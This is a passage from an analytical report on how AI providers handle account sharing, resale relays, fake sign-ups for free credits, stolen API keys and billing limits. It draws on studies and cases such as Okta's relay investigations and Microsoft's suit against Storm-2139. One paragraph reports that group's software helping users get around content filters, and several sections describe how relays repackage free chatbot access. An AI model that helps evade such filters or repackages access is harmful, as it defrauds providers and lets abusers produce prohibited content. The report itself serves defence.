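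Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, had a different explanation. He accused Anthropic of copying popular features into its own closed tool and then moving to "lock out open source". The Next Web also noted that the restriction came within weeks of Steinberger's announcement in February that he was joining OpenAI. He and an investor tried to persuade Anthropic to change course, but by their account they only delayed the restriction by a week.

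The cost problem was real, but its size is hard to judge. The Next Web estimated that a day of continuous OpenClaw use would cost $1,000 to $5,000 at API prices, but gave no source. SemiAnalysis estimated that Anthropic's $200 plan can supply at most about $8,000 of use a month, or roughly $1,850 a week. If the April allowance was similar, an agent that used $1,000 a day would have hit the weekly limit on its second day.

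The weekly limits weaken Anthropic's explanation, because they already capped what each account could use, whichever tool it ran. Anthropic could reply that its plans make money only because most subscribers leave much of their allowance unused, and agents that run all day use all of it. That is a good reason to lower the limits or charge more, but it applies equally to a customer who runs Claude Code all day, and the flat fee still covered Claude Code. Poor use of the cache is a better reason to treat the tools differently, but Anthropic could have counted uncached text more heavily against everyone's limits, so that inefficient tools would reach them sooner.

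Steinberger's charge has weaknesses too. He worked for a competitor, and Anthropic hadn't banned his tool. Anthropic gave subscribers a one-time credit equal to their monthly fee, which they could spend in third-party products, and offered up to 30% off extra usage bought in advance. Those concessions would make little sense if its only aim was to drive OpenClaw away.

OpenAI allowed subscribers to use their plans with such tools, but it may have accepted losses to win customers. SemiAnalysis estimated that OpenAI starts losing money on its plans at a lower level of use than Anthropic does. A former employee of several AI labs told Axios that people at OpenAI assumed its chief executive, Sam Altman, could always raise more money for computing, while Anthropic put more emphasis on efficiency. When Anthropic tightened its rules, OpenAI offered new business customers two months of free use of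 Codex, its coding agent.

On balance, Anthropic had a real reason to limit this kind of use, but the limit it chose also protected its own product. The public evidence doesn't show which mattered more.

Anthropic later changed the rule. In May, it announced that subscriptions would cover third-party tools again, through a separate monthly credit, but it paused that plan on 15 June. According to Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan*, updated in October, third-party apps still draw on a subscriber's ordinary limits, as does Anthropic's own kit for building agents. This may not always have been true for every customer. Junaid (2026), in *[PSA] Anthropic's Method to Losing Goodwill in a Few Easy Steps*, reported in July that an outside coding tool warned him that Anthropic would bill his use by the token, and that Anthropic then did so.

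Anthropic now has clearer rules on using a subscription on someone else's behalf. Its *Legal and compliance* bars developers from routing other people's requests through subscription accounts and from collecting or storing customers' login credentials. Another company may host an unmodified copy of Claude Code, but each user has to sign in with their own account or key, and the host may not resell the usage. These rules are better for accountability than a ban on particular tools, because a subscriber who runs an unusual tool alone is still one identifiable customer, while a service that relays other people's requests hides its customers behind an account even if it uses Anthropic's own software.

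### Google's restrictions and Copilot's credits

Google also restricted subscribers' accounts over similar use. This is harsher than charging list price, as Anthropic does, because a customer who misunderstood the rules loses service instead of getting a larger bill. Unlike a price change, though, a restriction acts directly on the account.

Google also seems to have tightened its usage limits, following Anthropic from a short limit to a weekly one. In *[Ultra] Why is “No weekly rate limit” no longer true?*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a subscriber to its Ultra plan complained that they had to wait more than two days for their allowance of Claude models to renew in the coding tool Antigravity. Google had described the plan as having an allowance that renewed every five hours, with no weekly limit. Another user later reported that Google had changed the description to "Highest weekly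 rate limits".

GitHub went further and dropped flat pricing for most of what Copilot does. Until June 2026, the service counted premium requests regardless of length, and customers who ran out could fall back on a cheaper model. On 1 June, GitHub replaced this system with credits equal to each plan's fee, so the $10 plan includes $10 of credit and the $39 plan includes $39. It also removed the fallback, so customers who run out of credit must pay for more or wait.

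After the change, individuals with annual subscriptions kept the old request-based pricing until their year ended, although GitHub raised the number of requests that each model used up. Someone who bought an annual plan in spring 2026 could still be on the old terms in December. Providers that sell annual plans may have to wait up to a year to close a price gap, unless they change the terms midway.

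GitHub lets customers exceed their credit and bills them for the extra usage at the end of the month, so a dishonest customer can use a lot and never pay. GitHub reserves the right to limit this extra spending based on an account's usage, billing history and verification status. Anthropic avoids the problem by selling extra usage in advance.

### Which limits discourage sharing

Each of these measures affects the provider's costs and the incentive to share in different ways.

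| Measure | Provider's cost | Sharing a login | Resale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-hour limit | Spreads use out, with little effect on a busy account's total | Awkward for people who work at the same time | Slows recovery of the fee |
| Weekly limit | Sets a maximum per account | Each person's use leaves less for the others | Caps sales per account |
| Restriction on outside tools | Reduces automated use | No effect if everyone uses the official app | Obstructs relays |
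| Paid extra usage | Covers use beyond the allowance | Holder pays for other people's extra use | No effect if the seller never turns it on |
| Credit equal to the fee | Covers all metered use | Removes most of the saving | Removes the profit from selling below list price |

Charging list price for extra usage helps the provider cover the cost of sharing and resale but does little to discourage either. An account holder who has turned on extra usage has some reason to keep the password private, because a guest could run up charges. But the risk is small, because Anthropic leaves the feature off by default and lets customers set a monthly spending limit. A reseller can avoid the charges by buying another subscription, which provides far more usage for the money.

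A five-hour limit discourages sharing among colleagues, who tend to need the account during the same hours, but it hardly affects friends on opposite sides of the world. Its main use against resale is to slow down throwaway accounts, as it does for unverified subscribers to Anthropic's $200 plan.

Weekly limits mainly control cost, but they also make sharing an account less attractive, because one person's heavy use can leave the others with nothing until the allowance renews. This probably works best on small groups of heavy users. Five light users may never notice the limit, and a reseller can spread customers over more accounts. Anthropic's $100 and $200 plans also have a separate weekly limit for Fable, which keeps a reseller from devoting the whole allowance to the model that buyers probably want most, without reducing what subscribers can do with other models.

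Restricting outside tools is the only one of these measures that acts on how requests reach the provider. A relay has to forward requests automatically instead of having a person type them into the official app, so the restriction targets resale well. But it also affects hobbyists who run their own agents, and relay operators have a strong incentive to make their traffic resemble that of an approved tool. It does not stop a group of friends from sharing one password to the official app.

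Including usage credit equal to the subscription fee does the most to reduce the incentive to share an account. Two people who split a $10 GitHub Copilot plan have $5 of credit each, so they gain little. Some incentive remains because GitHub doesn't meter code completion, the feature that suggests the next few lines as a programmer types. Two people who want only this feature can still split one fee.

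Metered pricing costs honest heavy users more. Under the old terms, a Copilot subscriber who ran long coding sessions could get far more than $10 worth of tokens for $10, and now has to buy the rest. Businesses using metered AI have also spent more than they planned. Axios reported that ServiceNow and Uber had both used up their token budgets for all of 2026 by May. A flat fee spares customers such surprises, which may be why Anthropic and OpenAI have kept their flat-rate allowances and added credits on top.

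### Personal agents on $20 plans

On 2 December 2026, OpenAI opened its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers who pay $20 a month, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*. OpenAI had launched them in September for more expensive plans. Dots can browse the web without waiting for a request, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects.

This puts the cheaper plans under the same strain as the $100 and $200 plans. A $20 subscriber who forgets about a chatbot for a week costs OpenAI almost nothing during that time, but an agent that checks email and prices in the background keeps using tokens. Whether the fee still covers the cost will depend on how much work the agents do unprompted and which models they use. If $20 customers start using most of their allowance, OpenAI will have to choose between the remedies that Anthropic and GitHub have tried.

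Personal agents may also discourage some sharing. People who lend a friend their chatbot password risk a little embarrassment over old conversations. If the account can also read their email and spend their money, they have a much stronger reason to keep the password to themselves. Resellers don't face this risk because they don't need to connect the accounts they sell to their own email or bank card, so agents are more likely to reduce casual sharing than organised resale. Agents also make constant activity normal on a $20 account, so requests at four in the morning are no longer much evidence that several people are using it.

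## Offering free tiers, trials and credits without funding fake accounts

A limit on each account does much less to cap one person's use when accounts are free than when they require a subscription, because that person can open more accounts without paying another monthly fee.

### Why a per-person allowance rewards extra accounts

Suppose a provider gives each customer $5 worth of usage a month and charges list price for the rest. Someone who needs $30 worth pays $25 with one account, $20 with two, and nothing with six. Until the accounts cover everything the person needs, each extra one saves

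A − c

in its first month, where A is the allowance at list price and c is the identity cost. A relay can keep going, because it sells whatever it doesn't need. But it gains from another account only if the allowance resells for more than the identity cost.

People who want the usage for themselves will accept a higher identity cost than resellers will. If an identity costs $1, a reseller who sells a $5 credit at 10% of list price gets $0.50 and loses money, while someone who uses the credit personally is still $4 better off. A sign-up check that ends resale of a small allowance may therefore not stop people from opening second accounts for their own use.

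Free tiers, trials and credits also differ in how quickly their allowances become available. The amounts in this table are hypothetical and apply if a seller uses each allowance as soon as it is available.

| Offer | Usage if banned after a day | After a month | After a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free tier worth 10 cents a day | $0.10 | $3 | $36.50 |
| 30-day trial worth 50 cents a day | $0.50 | $15 | $15 |
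| $100 credit | $100 | $100 | $100 |

To supply $1,000 worth of usage every month, a relay would need about 330 of these free-tier accounts, but could keep using them until the provider closed them. With $100 credits, it would need ten new accounts each month. Closing old accounts therefore does the most damage to a relay that relies on free tiers, but little to one that relies on credits, because the credits are spent before the ban. To stop the second kind of relay, the provider has to act at sign-up.

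Some offers combine a monthly allowance with a signup bonus, which rewards users for opening new accounts. Hou and colleagues describe the international edition of WorkBuddy, an assistant from the Chinese company Tencent, which gives free users 100 credits a month and new users another 250 that expire after 14 days. A new account therefore gets 350 credits in its first month, compared with 100 a month for an old one. ChatGPT gives some free access to people who haven't logged in, which is convenient for newcomers but leaves no account to ban.

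### Open-source projects that repackage free access

In November 2026, Hou and colleagues published a count of the public software that turns free access into unofficial APIs. To be counted, a project had to get free model use through a consumer website or app, offer its own API, and pass requests and replies between the two.

The researchers found 100 repositories (online project folders) by hand and judged that 76 qualified. They used the features of those 76 to search GitHub, then removed duplicates and repositories that only listed links, which left 5,032 candidates. Software screening and a coding agent that traced the path of each request cut these to 767, and a check of which services were really free cut them to 510. The researchers read all 510 and confirmed 507. They also read 100 of the rejected repositories and found two that belonged in the set. If that rate held for all the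 rejects, the search missed about 90 projects, but an estimate based on two cases is very uncertain.

The final set had 513 projects, with 1,588 separate paths from a project's API to one of 64 services. Most of the projects (477, or 93.0%) dated from 2026, and about half of the total appeared between August and October.

The growth is probably real, but the 93.0% overstates how new the software is. In 283 projects, some of the code was older than the repository, so many of these "new" projects started as copies or continuations of earlier work. The count also leaves out projects that their owners or GitHub had already deleted. Of the 199 projects that the researchers could follow for three full months, 110 had no changes in that time. The median project had one star, GitHub's form of bookmark, and the most popular had 75,841.

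Services with a free tier attracted 404 projects, services with a trial 209 and services with promotional credits 49. Some projects used more than one type. These counts don't show that credits are the safest thing to give away, because more services in the set had free tiers and the median service attracted two or three projects whichever kind of offer it made. Hou and colleagues also excluded paid subscriptions and developer APIs, and developer APIs are where people spend most cloud credits. A relay that runs on cloud credits already has an official API, so it doesn't need this kind of software.

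On 304 of the 1,588 paths (19.1%), the code could choose between several accounts or switch from one to another. An account pool needs this feature, but its presence doesn't show that anyone loaded the software with more than one account. The other paths would suit a hobbyist who wants to use a single free account from a different program, which usually breaks the provider's terms but doesn't give one person several accounts.

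Some operators go further. In April 2026, the maintainer of one project complained that people were registering accounts in bulk with DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, and using the project to serve others. DeepSeek's website was the most popular source in the study, used by 105 projects. Companies that don't sell AI can also end up supplying it. One project used the customer-service chatbot of the restaurant chain Chipotle to provide free help for coding tools.

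Of the 62 services with available terms, 58 forbade at least one of the practices the researchers examined, so a lack of rules can't explain these findings. Providers can't use the study to estimate how much usage they are losing, because it covers only public code and counts a project with one user the same as one that serves thousands.

### Fake sign-ups and pooled credits

Okta's August 2026 investigation came closer to measuring actual use. The relay that sold access at 5% to 15% of list price from pooled $100 cloud credits had a public status page that listed 881 users, 872 of them as active. Almost no online service has 99% of its registered users active, so the operator may have used "active" loosely. But if each customer used $150 worth of tokens a month, the low end of the average for Uber's engineers, the relay would need about 1,300 new credits every month. Either its customers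 used much less than that, or somebody was supplying accounts on a large scale.

Okta also examined sign-ups at an AI video company that offered a free trial. It logged more than 105,000 automated attempts from 251 network addresses, an average of over 400 per address. Many of the attempts used throwaway email addresses. Okta didn't say how many attempts succeeded.

Okta has given two different periods for that count. Its August report dates the attempts from 1 June 2023 to 1 July 2026, or about 93 a day. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026), an article on Okta's site, puts them in a single month of this year, or about 3,500 a day. The single month seems more likely, since the August report calls the activity recent and a mistyped year would explain the difference. The difference matters to a company deciding how much to spend on defences.

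Advertisements for accounts are poor evidence that the sellers can supply them. One seller offered Okta a ready-made account at the video company for $40, but had a history of cheating customers.

Okta and the payments company Stripe, the two main sources of figures, both sell sign-up protection. Lin and Wang, in *How Stripe Radar helps prevent free trial abuse*, reported that Stripe's software detected 6.2 times more abusive trials between November 2025 and February 2026. In its first two months, Stripe's new tool blocked more than 550,000 risky trials at four AI companies, which Stripe estimated would have cost them $4.4 million in computing, or about $8 a trial. In March 2026, according to Hou and colleagues, Stripe suspected multi-account abuse in 7.4% of sign-ups at AI companies. Two months later, Bakouch, in *Expanding Stripe Radar to protect more of your business*, put the share at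 more than one in six. This could be because abuse doubled or because Stripe changed what it counts.

Even a modest share of fake accounts can take a large part of the budget for free usage, because they use everything they get. Suppose 600 new accounts each get a $5 allowance, and 100 of them are fake. If the fake accounts use their full allowance and the 500 honest ones use $1 each on average, each group uses $500, so one-sixth of the accounts get half of the free usage.

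### GitHub's pause on Copilot trials

In April 2026, GitHub (2026) stopped offering new trials of Copilot Pro, its $10 plan, because of "a significant rise in abuse of our free trial system". On 13 April it also paused trials already running. Honest trial users had to pay or move to the more limited free plan. GitHub didn't say how many trials were abusive, or whether the abusers were reselling access or just avoiding the fee.

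GitHub had allowed each personal account one 30-day Copilot trial. In 2025, it required a payment method to start one. If that rule still applied in April, it had not been enough to prevent abuse. The trials were also unusually valuable because Copilot didn't yet charge by the token.

A week later, GitHub (2026) paused new sign-ups for its Student, Pro and Pro+ plans, this time to protect service quality for existing customers. Sign-ups reopened gradually from June, but GitHub's announcement of this, *Copilot individual plan sign-ups are reopening* (2026), did not mention trials. GitHub had called the pause on trials temporary and promised to announce their return. In late November, it still listed no Pro trial among its plans, so the pause had apparently lasted more than seven months.

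On 1 September, GitHub (2026) reopened its business plans to new customers paying by credit card or PayPal, but it introduced stricter vetting and required payment for each seat before anyone could use it.

By late November, GitHub was adding bonus credit to its paid individual plans, so that $10 bought $15 of usage, $39 bought $70 and $100 bought $200. This bonus is of little use to resellers, who would have to charge at least 67%, 56% or 50% of list price to recover the fee. Relays that sell at 10% to 30% of list price would lose money. Requiring a fee for each bonus discourages fake accounts, but it also means the bonus doesn't help people who can't pay.

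### Credits and discounts for start-ups, students and companies

Start-up credits are the largest grants, at up to $350,000 from Google. Okta found a second relay, with fewer than 1,000 users, that attributed its low prices to these credits. The evidence is weaker than for the $100 credits, because an example in the relay's instructions contained a marker typical of Google's cloud platform but the replies to Okta's own test didn't. The relay's claim may be only a sales pitch. Kirk went further and described bots that open fake accounts in bulk to pool both kinds of credit. Bots can plausibly collect $100 sign-up credits, but applying for start-up credits is harder to automate.

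A genuine start-up may be the bigger risk. Ten engineers who each use $250 worth of tokens a month would take more than eleven years to use up a $350,000 credit, at $30,000 a year. If the credit expires before then, the company loses nothing by selling the surplus at any price. An identity check would find nothing wrong, because the company described itself truthfully. To detect the resale, the provider would have to notice that a firm of ten was using as much as a firm of a hundred.

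AWS, Amazon's cloud division, lets start-ups spend its Activate credits on models from Anthropic, Meta and others through Bedrock, its service for renting models. This helps a young company compare models before it commits to one, but it also lets a reseller who gets hold of the credits offer the models that buyers ask for by name.

Percentage discounts are much less attractive to resellers than free credit. A reseller who buys at a 20% corporate discount has to charge 80% of list price to break even, and one who buys at half price has to charge 50%. Neither can compete with a relay that charges 10%, although they might find customers in countries that the provider doesn't serve. Resale from a corporate account is more likely to come from employees. An employee whose company pays for an underused seat can sell the unused portion at no personal cost, just like a developer with a half-used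 subscription. A budget for each user limits how much they can sell.

A discount of 100%, such as GitHub's free plan for verified students, works like a renewing grant. Its value to a reseller depends on the cost of passing as a student. In March 2026, GitHub moved students to a separate plan with a different choice of models (GitHub, 2026). Students could no longer select GPT-5.4 or Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models, and some lost access to them just before a hackathon, according to PiunikaWeb's *GitHub Copilot student plan removes premium models like Claude Opus and Sonnet* (2026).

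GitHub gave cost as its reason, saying in a statement reproduced in Briefly's *GitHub removes some models from free Copilot student plan* that it wanted to keep Copilot free for "millions of students around the world". The statement didn't mention resale, so the change isn't evidence that student accounts were supplying relays. It does show that honest students can lose access to models when a provider cuts back a free plan.

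### Smaller grants

The simplest way to make fake accounts less profitable is to give each account less. How much this hurts honest newcomers depends on what they want to try. At Fable 5.2's list prices, a question with 1,000 tokens of input and 500 of output costs 2.8 cents, so $5 pays for about 180 questions, but only one coding session like the $4 example at the start. On a model at a quarter of the price, $5 would pay for about 700 questions or five sessions.

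A small grant is enough to find out what a chatbot can do and, on a cheaper model, to try some programming, but it isn't enough to build anything. The people who lose most are those whose only budget would have been a large grant, such as students with final-year projects. A provider can partly make up for this by giving larger grants to the groups it most wants to reach, but it then has to check that each recipient belongs to one of those groups.

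### Credits in stages

A provider can also keep the total and pay it out in parts. Suppose it splits a $100 credit into five payments of $20 and catches half of the remaining fake accounts before each new payment. The average fake account then collects

20 × (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + 0.0625) = $38.75

while an honest customer who stays gets the full $100. If the provider catches only one fake in ten between payments, the average fake collects about $82. Staging therefore adds little unless the provider uses the time to look at what the accounts are doing.

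AWS releases its sign-up credit in stages, but this gives it little time to ban a seller. It grants $100 immediately and $20 more for each of five activities, such as launching a virtual computer or trying Bedrock. The activities teach newcomers how to use the service, but a determined seller can complete them too, and has half of the credit before starting. AWS may get better protection from its free plan's rule, which excludes any service that would use up the whole credit at once. Like Anthropic's five-hour limit, this rule gives the provider more time to ban a seller.

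Staging the credit makes honest users wait. Someone with a free weekend and an idea for a program would rather have $100 now than $20 a month for five months. But nobody needs a payment card or an identity document, and people who come back every month, as most students on a course will, eventually receive the full amount.

### A card on file

Providers differ on whether free users must give card details. Google Cloud places a temporary hold on a card before its free trial starts, without taking any money. AWS doesn't require a payment method from most new customers, but it may ask for one to verify their identity.

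Requiring a card makes fake accounts more expensive to create, and it lets a payments company compare sign-ups across many businesses. Lin and Wang write that Stripe can see whether a card has started other trials and whether a later charge on it failed, and can recognise brands of virtual card, which exist only as numbers. But some abusers sign up with payment methods that turn out to be invalid, and GitHub's experience suggests that a card requirement alone won't protect a generous trial from abuse.

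Automatic screening also turns away some honest people. Stripe says its tool predicts trial abuse with 90% accuracy, but doesn't define accuracy. It could mean that the tool misjudges one in ten honest customers and one in ten abusers. Among 600 sign-ups with 100 abusers, it would then block 90 abusers and 50 honest people, so more than a third of those blocked would be honest. If Stripe instead means that nine out of ten blocked trials are abusive, only a tenth would be honest. A provider that buys such a tool should ask what the accuracy figure measures, and let blocked people appeal.

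The greater harm is to people who never reach the screening. Many students, and many people in poorer countries, don't have a card that a foreign website will accept. Those who do have one risk being charged. In *Free Trial credits not applied to Gemini API charges*, a post on Google's developer forum, a new customer with about €260 of trial credit reported a card bill of €60.70 for using Gemini. The customer wrote that Google had stopped accepting the credit for Gemini in March without making this clear. A student developer describes the same surprise in *Unexpected Credit Card Charges*. These are only two complaints, but they show how a restriction that protects the provider can cost a newcomer money once a card is on file.

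One compromise is to let people try chat without giving a card. Stripe's *How to prevent free trial abuse in SaaS and AI products* recommends requiring a payment method or other verification only when a trial user wants to run agents, which can use a lot of computing before anyone notices. But as more useful work moves to agents, chat alone will be a poorer introduction to what the models can do.

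### Credits that exclude the most capable models

Providers can lower the resale value of free usage by limiting which models it covers. The relay with 872 active users advertised Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models, which it couldn't have supplied from credits that excluded them. Google Cloud's $300 credit can't be used for Claude, because it doesn't cover other companies' managed models. GitHub applies a milder restriction to its Free and Student plans, where Copilot picks the model for each request, so a reseller can't promise customers a particular one.

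Giving free users a weaker model doesn't end repackaging. The four services that appeared most often in the study by Hou and colleagues were the free websites of DeepSeek, Gemini, Qwen and ChatGPT, so many people want what those sites give away. But this remedy has a safety advantage that the others lack, because if a fake account gets through, the person behind it gets only a weaker model.

Limiting newcomers to cheaper models is also the easiest restriction for most of them to accept, because the cheaper models of late 2026 are good enough for homework, letters and a first program. Students who need the best model for serious work are the exception, but a school can vouch for them, so a larger grant to verified students is easier to defend than the same grant to anyone with an email address.

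These trade-offs favour offering everyone a small renewing allowance on cheaper models, with no card required, and reserving large credits and the strongest models for people who have paid, passed a check or built up some history. AWS (2025) names students and early entrepreneurs among the people its credits are for, and most of them could get more under this arrangement by proving who they are. It works least well for a self-taught programmer with no school, employer or card. Their allowance should grow with the age and record of the account, since they can wait for access and a seller of throwaway accounts would rather not.

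## Protecting per-token billing from stolen keys and cards

If providers charged everyone list price for every token, nobody could buy usage below that price and resell it at a discount. But people using somebody else's account would still pay nothing, so per-token billing doesn't remove their profit, and it can let them take much more.

The usage limits on a flat-rate plan also apply to a thief. SemiAnalysis estimates that Anthropic's $200 plan can supply at most about $8,000 worth of usage a month. An API account billed by the token has no usage allowance, so a thief can keep using it until it reaches a spending limit or somebody notices. A reseller who charges 10% of list price can make $25 a month from a stolen key with a $250 limit, and $10,000 from one with a $100,000 limit.

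### Stolen keys and login sessions

Thieves find API keys in published code, in files on infected computers, and in poorly protected software online. In March 2026, a thief stole a key from METR, a research group that tests what AI models can do. METR (2026) reported that the key was in a researcher's personal project, which was open to the internet for several days because its login check had failed. The thief used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks.

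METR's usage was normally heavy and irregular, so the theft didn't stand out. METR got no bill because the model's developer had given it the credits for free, and spending limits couldn't be set on that kind of key at the time.

Thieves can also take over a login session. After someone logs in, a website stores a code in their browser so they don't have to log in again. Some malware copies these codes, and a thief with a valid one may be able to use the account without a password or a second security check.

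In September 2026, Okta published an analysis of data that such malware had collected from 5,871 infected machines in 162 countries. Criminals had released the data free on the messaging app Telegram to attract paying customers. It included 561 session codes for Anthropic accounts, taken from 404 of the machines (about 7%). Of these codes, 164 had not expired when the data came out. Okta also found 24 working API keys for Google's Gemini models, OpenAI and two smaller services.

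Okta concluded that most of the machines held AI-related sessions, but this depends on counting Google sessions, which appeared on 4,144 machines. A Google login also covers email and other services, so many of those people may never have used Gemini. An unexpired code doesn't always work, because some companies accept requests only from known network addresses. The data also comes from one free sample, which may differ from what criminals sell.

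Even so, sessions seem much easier to steal than keys, since there was only one working key for every 245 machines. But a stolen session on a flat-rate plan usually gives a thief only what is left of the allowance, while a single stolen key can leave its owner with a very large bill.

Separately from its data, Okta cited three recent losses. One was METR's loss of free credits worth $600,000. Kirk describes the other two, a software architect who received a $25,000 bill in April and an organisation whose bill reached nearly $1 million before anyone stopped the fraud. Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), whose title uses a term for the theft of model access, also reports victims with fraudulent bills in the hundreds of thousands of dollars. According to eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Can Cost Up to $1 Million* (2026), some attacks have run up more than $100,000 a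 day. People report these cases because they are so large, so we can infer little from them about a typical theft.

### Stolen cards and reversed payments

A thief with a stolen card opens their own account and pays with somebody else's money. The provider has a customer with a false identity and will probably lose the payment too. When the cardholder notices the charge and disputes it, the bank takes the payment back from the provider, possibly weeks after the thief has used the tokens. A dishonest customer can do the same with their own card by using the service and then telling the bank they never authorised the payment.

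*An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* (Willison, 2026) lists stolen cards and reversed payments among the sources of cheap resold access. Per-token pricing has no effect on either. Requiring payment in advance helps only a little, because a successful payment shows that a card works but not whose it is.

Providers can limit how much credit a new customer can buy. According to OpenAI's *Setting up and managing prepaid API billing*, the maximum balance depends on an account's usage and payment history. If a customer disputes a payment, OpenAI removes the same amount of credit. This recovers most of the credit if the customer has barely started spending, but if they have already used $90 of a $100 purchase, only $10 is left to take back.

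### Public chatbots

A company can also pay for a stranger's usage without losing a key or a password. Many firms run an AI support chatbot on their website and pay for every token it processes. Unless the firm restricts what visitors can do, they can use the chatbot for unrelated work. Hou and colleagues found a project that did this with Chipotle's. Willison reports that resellers also route their customers' requests through unprotected support chatbots.

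Automated visitors can run up charges too. *I spent $200 a month to SEO-poison Google search results* (Yue, 2026) describes a demonstration website on which Gemini generated a new page for every visit. Google's web crawler kept following the links, and each visit produced another page with more links. Yue discovered this after finding a $600 charge from Google on a card statement.

Replacing the key doesn't help in these cases, because nobody has stolen it. The provider sees only requests from a legitimate business customer, so the website's owner has to limit how much each visitor can use or what the assistant will answer.

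### How billing affects the size of the loss

Many cloud services bill in arrears, meaning that customers use the service first and pay later. This is convenient for honest customers, but a theft can continue for weeks before a bill reveals it. The loss is whichever of these is smaller:

r × t or L + r × e

where

- r is the list price of what the thief uses in an hour
- t is the number of hours before someone notices and stops the theft
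- L is the amount the account can still spend before it reaches its limit
- e is the number of hours the provider takes to enforce the limit

Without a limit, only the first expression applies.

The table assumes that a thief runs up $1,500 an hour in charges, a rate suggested by real cases. Tom's Hardware's *Gemini API key thief racks up $82,314 in charges* reported that the charges built up in 48 hours, or about $1,700 an hour, at a firm that usually spent $180 a month. METR's thief averaged about $1,200 an hour. The table also assumes that limits take effect ten minutes late, which lets the thief run up another $250.

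| Billing arrangement | Stopped after 2 hours | After 2 days | After 3 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| In arrears, no limit | $3,000 | $72,000 | $756,000 |
| In arrears, $1,000 left under a hard limit | $1,250 | $1,250 | $1,250 |
| $100 prepaid, no automatic top-ups | $350 | $350 | $350 |
| $100 prepaid, up to $500 of automatic top-ups | $850 | $850 | $850 |
| $100 prepaid, unlimited automatic top-ups | $3,000 | $72,000 | $756,000 |

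A limit caps the loss even if nobody notices the theft quickly. If there were no limit, the thief would use more in six hours than Anthropic's $200 subscription can supply in a month. The hard limit and the $500 cap on top-ups renew monthly, so losses under them could be higher if the theft continued into the next month.

The last row shows that prepayment protects a customer only if the balance can run out. OpenAI turns on automatic top-ups by default when a customer sets up billing, and the monthly limit on them is optional. A customer who accepts the defaults may believe only $10 is at risk, although OpenAI can keep charging the card until a payment fails.

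Spending alerts cannot replace a hard limit. OpenAI's *Spend limits* explains that an alert leaves the account running, while a hard limit stops requests, though not instantly. Alerts can also arrive late. TechRadar describes a developer who cancelled a key within minutes of receiving an alert, but the billing system was so far behind that the charges had already reached $15,400.

In 2026, Google introduced prepayment for new Gemini API accounts, which *Prepay for the Gemini API to get more control over your spend* presents as a way to avoid surprise charges. Customers with a consistent payment history can switch to paying in arrears. According to Google's *Billing*, the API stops when a prepaid balance reaches zero, though delays can let the balance fall slightly below that. Google subtracts any overspending from the customer's next purchase.

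Google also puts a monthly ceiling on each account, starting at $250. The ceiling rises automatically to $2,000 once the customer has paid $100 and three days have passed since the first payment. After $1,000 in payments and 30 days, it rises to $20,000 or more. This suits a growing business, but the charges from a theft could help an account qualify for a higher ceiling if payments from the victim's card keep going through. A limit that the customer sets is safer because it doesn't rise with spending.

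Some customers have reported bills above limits they thought would protect them. In The Register's *Google users fight for refunds as unauthorized API usage bills soar*, one customer said their caps should have stopped any bill over $250. Tom's Hardware reported an $18,000 bill for a customer with a $7 budget and a $1,400 spending cap. A provider that advertises a limit should therefore state whether the limit is only a warning, whether it can rise and how long it takes to stop requests.

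Hard limits can hurt honest customers, because reaching one can shut down a working product. A firm that normally spends $180 a month could set a limit of $500 and rarely notice it. Choosing a limit is much harder for an organisation such as METR, whose experiments can suddenly need a huge number of tokens. Google offers neither prepayment nor spend caps on the Gemini API to customers who pay by invoice. If these customers are mostly large companies, the accounts where a thief could run up the largest bills have less automatic protection than smaller ones.

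### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

Microsoft's lawsuit against a group it calls Storm-2139 describes in unusual detail how stolen keys can supply a relay. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that the group took API keys from several customers of the Azure OpenAI Service, through which Microsoft rents out OpenAI's models. According to the complaint, the group's software sent users' image requests through a relay that used the stolen keys, and helped users find ways around Microsoft's content filters. The group allegedly produced thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities without their consent.

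In late July 2024, Microsoft noticed that customers' keys were being used to generate prohibited content, and its investigation found that someone had stolen them. Monitoring for misuse exposed the theft, but it might not have caught everyone who used the relay, because three of the seven users in the complaint did not appear to have made anything that broke Microsoft's content rules.

Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in December 2024. In February 2025, it named four alleged developers, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam (*Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI*, 2025). By then, a court had allowed it to seize a website the group depended on. Suspected members responded by blaming one another, some in emails to Microsoft's lawyers. One email described a relay with more than 3,500 users, but the senders had reasons to exaggerate what their rivals had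 done.

Microsoft said it was preparing to refer the case to criminal authorities. *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, Microsoft's later summary of its cases, says that seizing the group's domains cut off its income. The entry on this case lists no judgment, damages or arrests, although the same page includes prison sentences for members of a different group in Egypt. The lawsuit disrupted one operation and probably frightened some of the people involved, but there is no public evidence that it stopped them from using stolen keys elsewhere.

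The complaint doesn't state how much the group took. It puts Microsoft's loss above $5,000, but that figure is a threshold in American computer-fraud law, not an estimate of the total.

### Why investigations begin with the victim

When a thief uses a stolen key, the provider's records show the name, payment history and contact details of the customer it was stolen from. Kirk points out that this makes criminals who use stolen AI access for other attacks harder to trace.

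On Azure, Microsoft's software flags prohibited content or suspicious patterns, and employees may review what it flags. Microsoft emails the customer, who usually gets a chance to explain. This can help if the key was stolen, because a real company can say that it didn't make the requests and cancel the key, whereas nobody behind a fake account would do that.

But the provider still doesn't know who the thief is. Cancelling the key protects the victim, but the thief can return under a new identity by getting another key. A severe response can harm the victim further. In *Urgent Request for Remediation and Compensation Plan*, a post on Google's developer forum, a customer reported $1,900 in unauthorised charges. Google had suspended the customer's project for activity that it recognised as consistent with hijacking.

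A victim's past usage can also make theft harder to notice. Usage worth $1,500 an hour is an obvious warning at a small firm that spends $180 a month, but at METR it looked like another experiment. Providers that trust an account because of its long payment history need to check whether its current usage still fits that customer.

Someone who steals a customer's access may also get that customer's privileges. Microsoft lets some approved customers turn off abuse monitoring, and then stores none of their prompts. It also gives some trusted customers full control over its content filters. METR holds keys to unreleased models and to models without the usual safeguards. It found no sign that anyone had taken those keys, but it was attacked again in May 2026 by people who may have been looking for access to the most advanced models. Vetting customers before giving them special access is sensible,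 but that access makes their keys more attractive to steal.

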